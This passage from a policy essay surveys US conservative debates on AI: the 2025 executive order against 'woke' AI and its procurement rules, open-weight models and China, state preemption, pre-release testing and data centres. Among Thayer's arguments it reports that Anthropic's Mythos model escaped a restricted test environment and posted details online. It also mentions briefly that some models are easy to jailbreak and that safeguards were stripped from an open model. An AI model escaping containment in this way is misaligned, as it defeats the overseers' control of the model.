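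Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers only the LLMs that federal agencies buy, and expresses reluctance to regulate the private market. Agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
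- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Contracts must include these terms. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user types anything.

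The order prohibits developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, but the bias studies don't establish intent. Michigan Public (2025) reported that AI scholars see no proof that anyone designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers, and Rozado has warned against inferring such intent from his results. A model could lean left on all four of his measures because of the text it learned from, in which case its developer would not have broken the rule.

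### Rufo's part, and Rozado's

Sacks publicly credited Rufo, writing on X that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", he told them "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo". Rufo replied that he had helped to define the term and to "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems", apparently meaning the written principles that companies use to shape their models. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) includes both statements.

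The order uses "woke" only in its title and never defines it. It does describe what "DEI" means in AI, including distorting facts about race or sex, altering who appears in images, and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Rufo's advice may have influenced that passage, though neither he nor Sacks identified any wording as Rufo's.

Like Rozado's proposals of January 2025, the order relies on government buying power and disclosure. But it names one side's ideology as the main danger, while Rozado wanted models to stay out of partisan disputes about values in general. The order doesn't require research into how models reach their answers, or the independent monitoring he asked for. It cites no studies, and AP News traced its ideas to the podcasts and social media posts of Sacks and other investors. Rozado's report came out six months before the order, but that doesn't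 show that the report influenced it.

### How agencies apply the order

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed instructions in December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Every new contract for an LLM must require compliance with the two principles. Vought restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". He gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and create a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The instructions expire after two years unless his office extends them.

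At minimum, a vendor has to provide its acceptable use policy, guides for users, a channel for complaints, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. An agency can ask for more, including system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. One test Vought suggests uses pairs of prompts on political topics, but he sets no pass mark. Agencies can therefore approve a model without measuring its political bias.

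The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, had more trouble turning the principles into a contract clause. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their AI complied. The June draft required them to ensure compliance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Many contractors resell or build on models that others trained, and a trade coalition told the agency that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts, asked the agency to withdraw the rule.

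The agency largely gave way in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come. The clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", and requires contractors to make only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that makes a model's output more biased.

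Other departments are applying the order too. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, reminded the armed services that compliance is mandatory and gave them template language to adapt for each purchase.

### Does the order amount to censorship?

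Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under Biden, compared the order to China's use of state power against views its government dislikes. China regulates AI companies directly, with its internet authority auditing models and requiring companies to filter banned subjects. Secreto called the American approach "softer but still coercive" because companies that want federal contracts have a strong reason to censor themselves. Civil rights advocates also worried that companies would give up work on preventing racial and gender discrimination by AI systems.

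Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the comparison. He told AP News that the order doesn't make companies produce or avoid any particular output. By his reading, it even allows an ideological agenda, as long as the developer discloses any deliberate steering. He called this "pretty light touch".

The text mostly supports Chilson, since it allows vendors to comply through disclosure and tells officials not to be too prescriptive. But Secreto's argument doesn't depend on an explicit ban. A company that can't tell what officials will regard as ideological may be cautious, particularly if it could lose a contract and have to pay the removal costs. Hall made a similar point about the missing definition in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, writing that the administration had not explained how to measure ideological bias or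 how to avoid sliding into censorship. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their bias tests within four months of the order. They could have been responding to pressure, but both also had commercial reasons to seek the trust of users of all parties, and OpenAI maintained in July 2025 that ChatGPT already met the order's aims.

The GSA's final clause has eased this concern but not removed it. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, said that testing models for bias is reasonable but that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, also thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but that the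 shorter clause leaves less room for this than the drafts did.

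## What do the Institute's authors want on regulation and China, and who on the right disagrees?

Most people who write about AI for the Manhattan Institute or *City Journal* want the government to leave ordinary AI products alone, though some make a large exception for national security. Elsewhere on the American right, people disagree about whether states may regulate AI, whether Washington should test new models, and whether towns may refuse data centres.

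### The 2024 playbook

Nick Whitaker wrote *A Playbook for AI Policy* as advice for the next administration, and the Manhattan Institute published it in July 2024. It has four principles: keep the American lead in AI, protect the country from AI-powered threats, build the government's own expertise, and protect "human integrity and dignity".

Whitaker favors light regulation but worries about security, so he sorts AI systems by what they could do. He would leave most "narrow" systems, such as translation software, largely unregulated, and use existing rules where AI gives medical, financial or legal advice. He wants scrutiny of military systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, because a developer can't know everything a new model can do until someone tests it.

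He wanted to keep a threshold from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and count a model as powerful if training it took more than 10^26 calculations. Developers and the government's AI Safety Institute would test models above the threshold for abilities such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction or spreading on their own. If models of a certain size proved harmless, the threshold would rise. Computing power is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to danger, because distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one below the threshold.

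Whitaker's main worry about China was theft, and he argued that protecting the laboratories' secrets would do more than restricting chip exports. He argued that training methods matter more than the weights, because a thief can use the methods to build better models later. He cited an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for an image recognition task every nine months. At that rate, a spy who stole two years of progress would need only about a sixth of the computing power for the same task. He proposed new export rules that would require laboratories to meet federal cybersecurity standards, but rejected the stricter rules that apply to weapons makers, which would stop many foreign researchers from working at the laboratories. He also wanted more green cards for these researchers, with security checks on those from hostile countries.

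The playbook proposes a large role for government, considering it comes from a free-market think tank. Whitaker wanted the Commerce Department to spend about as much on AI safety as Britain, which he put at £100 million a year, and to pay AI specialists at least 30% above normal federal rates. Companies would have to report serious incidents, as operators of critical infrastructure must report cyberattacks. On political bias, he trusted the market to offer chatbots of different leanings, as it does with television, but he wanted closer scrutiny if courts or public universities used them.

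Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which also ended the threshold. The AI Safety Institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department.

### A trade for open weights

Whitaker was wary of open-weight models. He noted that researchers had stripped the safeguards from one of Meta's models for less than $200, and he wanted the Commerce Department to have the power to restrict such releases, but not to use it immediately. In an October 2026 brief for the Manhattan Institute, Gupta, Fuller and Speer proposed that the government give American laboratories a reason to publish more open-weight models.

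They argue that developers choose Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek mainly for their low price, which competition among the companies that host them pushes down towards the cost of the computing. American companies release open models only occasionally, so a developer who builds a product on one can't count on a successor.

Quality, as well as price, may draw developers to Chinese open models. Brookings, a centrist think tank, argues that people choose these models because they are extremely good. In *Model Panic*, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, writes that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, performs within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. If quality matters this much, a regular supply of mediocre American models won't win many developers back.

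Gupta, Fuller and Speer see several risks in relying on Chinese models. The companies that make them must obey Beijing's laws and content rules. Tests have also found the models much easier to "jailbreak" (persuade to ignore their safeguards) and easier for attackers to hijack. Several write less secure code depending on who the user is. Brookings complains that people who want to restrict Chinese models usually offer little or no evidence of a security threat. That is unfair to this brief, which cites a CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models, though that evaluation can't establish the same faults in every Chinese model. A company can keep its data away from China by running the weights on its own computers, but that doesn't fix flaws in the model itself.

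The authors would attach a condition to a safe harbour that the leading American laboratories want from Congress. The safe harbour would protect the laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation. In return, a laboratory that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The authors concede that this is a market intervention, but consider it a minimal one.

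An academic paper, *Position* (2025), had proposed a similar but compulsory scheme. Leading laboratories would have to release small "analog" versions of their models after a set delay, a rule enforced through export-control law. Gupta, Fuller and Speer would let each laboratory decline.

### Would the trade work?

The most serious objection to open models is that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. Even an industry letter against banning open models, published by Microsoft (2026), acknowledges this and adds that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues against open models on the same grounds, saying that the developer can no longer cut off a user or update the safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

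The authors' answer is the evaluation before release, but its value depends on what the evaluators test. An August 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press notes that users can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards in minutes, so evaluators would need to test the model without them, and preferably after someone had fine-tuned it to do harm. They could still miss a danger that people discover only later. Independent evaluators may also be hard to find. A June commentary on the same site argued that even CAISI is not free of industry influence, and that METR, a respected nonprofit tester, gets computing credits from the laboratories it works with.

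Publishing a model's weights could also help rivals distil it, because they could generate as many answers as they like on their own machines, where the developer can't see or block them. The safe harbour would help laboratories work together to protect their newest models, but that cooperation can't protect a model that is already public.

The damage would be smaller if the published models were old, but then fewer people would want them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar for other skills, an American model published a year after its debut would probably be worse than the Chinese models it was meant to replace. A model published after three months could compete, but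 the laboratory would give away much more. The proposal depends on finding a delay that satisfies both the laboratories and the developers, and it is hard to see one that would.

The laboratories might refuse the deal. They seem to want the safe harbour. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other laboratories about security problems. But it also quotes a 2024 analysis suggesting that official guidance might reassure them. If antitrust regulators issued such guidance, the laboratories could get much of what they want without publishing anything. If only some laboratories accepted the deal, cooperation against theft would have gaps, and those that stayed out could study their competitors' published models for free.

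Commentators disagree about how much a laboratory would lose by publishing its models. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has argued that open weights threaten the investment needed to build the most advanced models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free substitutes pose little threat as long as customers will pay extra for the best model. That argument supports publishing older models, although laboratories that also sell cheaper products would still lose some of that revenue.

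### *City Journal* on state laws, jobs and risk

*City Journal*'s case against state AI laws comes from an outsider, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. In July 2025, the Senate removed from Trump's budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Later that month, Thierer urged Congress to try again. He counted more than 1,000 state and local AI measures under consideration, about a quarter of them in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, and warned that these large Democratic-led states would set the rules for everyone. A survey of state proposals had found 57 definitions of terms such as "artificial intelligence". Even Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, said it would create a "complex compliance regime" and asked for federal preemption.

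Thierer's count of bills overstates the problem, because most bills never become law. He cites as a precedent the federal laws of 1996 and 1998 that overrode conflicting state rules and, he says, helped the internet grow. But by his own account Congress replaced those rules with a national framework, whereas a moratorium alone would have blocked state rules without replacing them.

Thierer and Whitaker agree that Washington should set the rules, but Whitaker wanted it to do considerably more. Thierer criticises Biden for creating "a new AI safety bureaucracy", while Whitaker wanted that bureaucracy to have much more money.

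Brian Chau addressed the risk of catastrophe in a *City Journal* reply to *AI 2027*, a forecast that includes a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone. In passages he reprinted in his newsletter, From the New World, Chau argues that research fields follow an S-curve, with fast progress at first that slows as the remaining problems get harder. AI may eventually follow this pattern, but the curve doesn't show when progress will slow, and AI has kept improving quickly since he wrote. He also cites an estimate by Will Rinehart, of the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), that complying with one federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. Chau says such burdens keep startups out of the market, but that rule was aimed at developers of very large models, and most startups don't develop those.

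On jobs, City Journal favours deregulation. *“Pro-Worker AI” Means Deregulation* (2026) calls on states to remove restrictions on labour, and *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* (2026) opposes a progressive plan to share the gains from AI. Whitaker was more tentative in 2024, when he thought the effect on employment was too uncertain to justify government action and asked only for a yearly report from the White House's economists.

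### The right's dispute over state laws

The failed moratorium divided conservatives. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* describes the Trump coalition as an uneasy alliance between libertarians from the technology industry and social conservatives. The libertarians wanted the moratorium, which would have cancelled existing state laws and prevented new ones. Social conservatives and defenders of states' rights helped defeat it.

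The two camps agree on more than their dispute suggests. The *American Affairs* essay objects to Colorado's law as strongly as Thierer does, and for the same reason: it would write progressive ideas of fairness into software. The essay is also dismissive of talk of human extinction. But it warns about students who no longer write their own essays and lonely people who fall in love with chatbots, and it argues for keeping AI products away from children until the products meet design standards. For conservatives who share these concerns, blocking Colorado's law does not justify a ban that also stops states from protecting children. A narrower preemption law that left child safety to the states might win some of them over, though not those who object to federal control in principle.

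Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025, but an order cannot repeal state laws. In the months around it, Frazier and Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* and The American Mind's *We Shouldn’t Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy* repeated the call for a national standard. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, reported for the Associated Press that Congress had stalled while state legislators continued, moving from sweeping bills to narrower ones on chatbots and children, AI in the workplace, and preventing catastrophes. This shift weakens Thierer's warning about sweeping mandates, but many narrow laws can still conflict.

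By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on the most advanced AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. Whitaker had asked for much the same rules in 2024, but from the federal government. Someone with his views would object to these laws mostly because states passed them. Those who think such rules are unnecessary at any level of government disagree with him more deeply.

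The November 2026 elections have given advocates of a federal law another chance. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but would need to get it past Trump's veto. He hopes that this will push them towards a light federal law. Congress could equally pass no law, which would leave the states in charge.

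### Should Washington test new models?

A second dispute began in May 2026, when the White House moved towards vetting advanced models before release. Until then, according to the Civitas Institute, the administration had seemed to firmly support rapid deployment, while its critics demanded tests.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued for government intervention that month in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He says companies seeking profit won't reliably protect children, privacy, competition or national security. One of his examples is Anthropic's Mythos model, which escaped a restricted test environment and then posted details of its escape online. He compares AI with social media, where he thinks the government waited until a few companies were too powerful to control. He proposes only targeted rules on transparency,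 accountability and fair access.

Whitaker could probably accept much of that, since he also wanted mandatory tests and incident reports. They differ more over harms to ordinary users and the power of large companies. Thayer wants rules for both, while Whitaker confined himself to national security and a few acute abuses such as deepfake pornography. The October 2026 brief is further from Thayer on competition. He lists antitrust law among the rules that keep markets working, and the brief proposes relaxing it for some of the companies he distrusts if they share their technology.

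Free-market groups objected to compulsory testing. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were already voluntarily letting CAISI test their models, and that a government that could block releases could hold models "hostage for political concessions". The federal review was formally voluntary by August, but the Tech Policy Press commentary that month called it "voluntary in name only", because officials could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. Conservatives who fear political pressure on AI companies therefore have reason to worry about informal threats as well as legal powers.

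Conn Carroll, a conservative columnist, would rely on the courts rather than give an agency control over AI releases. *The Hammurabi solution to AI* (Carroll, 2026) proposes strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product causes even if it wasn't careless. Strict liability would encourage the lawsuits that Frazier and Thierer fear, and it suits ordinary injuries better than a catastrophe that costs more than any company could pay.

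Bret Swanson of the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank, distrusts both state regulation and close ties between Washington and the biggest laboratories. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, he argues that competition between open and closed models is often the best regulation. He would probably like the supply of open models that Gupta, Fuller and Speer want, but he might object to their method, because a safe harbour granted in exchange for government conditions looks like the partnership he warns against.

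### Data centres

Whitaker wanted to deregulate energy production and data-centre construction so that companies could train their best models in the United States. He projected in 2024 that training a single leading model could need 100 gigawatts of power by 2030, about a quarter of the country's current output. The projection extrapolates from a short, very steep trend, but his case for more power doesn't require demand to get that high.

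Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has proposed a bill that would let local communities veto data centres. Sanjana Friedman groups it with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building them. In her *City Journal* article, excerpted in the magazine's newsletter, she predicts more laws against AI and possibly violent resistance, and blames "technophobic activist groups" for future protests. Swanson also calls a moratorium in New York misguided.

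Friedman's description doesn't fit everyone who might use a local veto, since a resident can object to higher electricity bills or a large building nearby without fearing the technology. DeSantis's bill would let such people decide for themselves, an idea that conservatives often support. The builders reply that the whole country needs these buildings, even if the town doesn't want them. Thierer similarly argues that a few states shouldn't set the terms for a national market.
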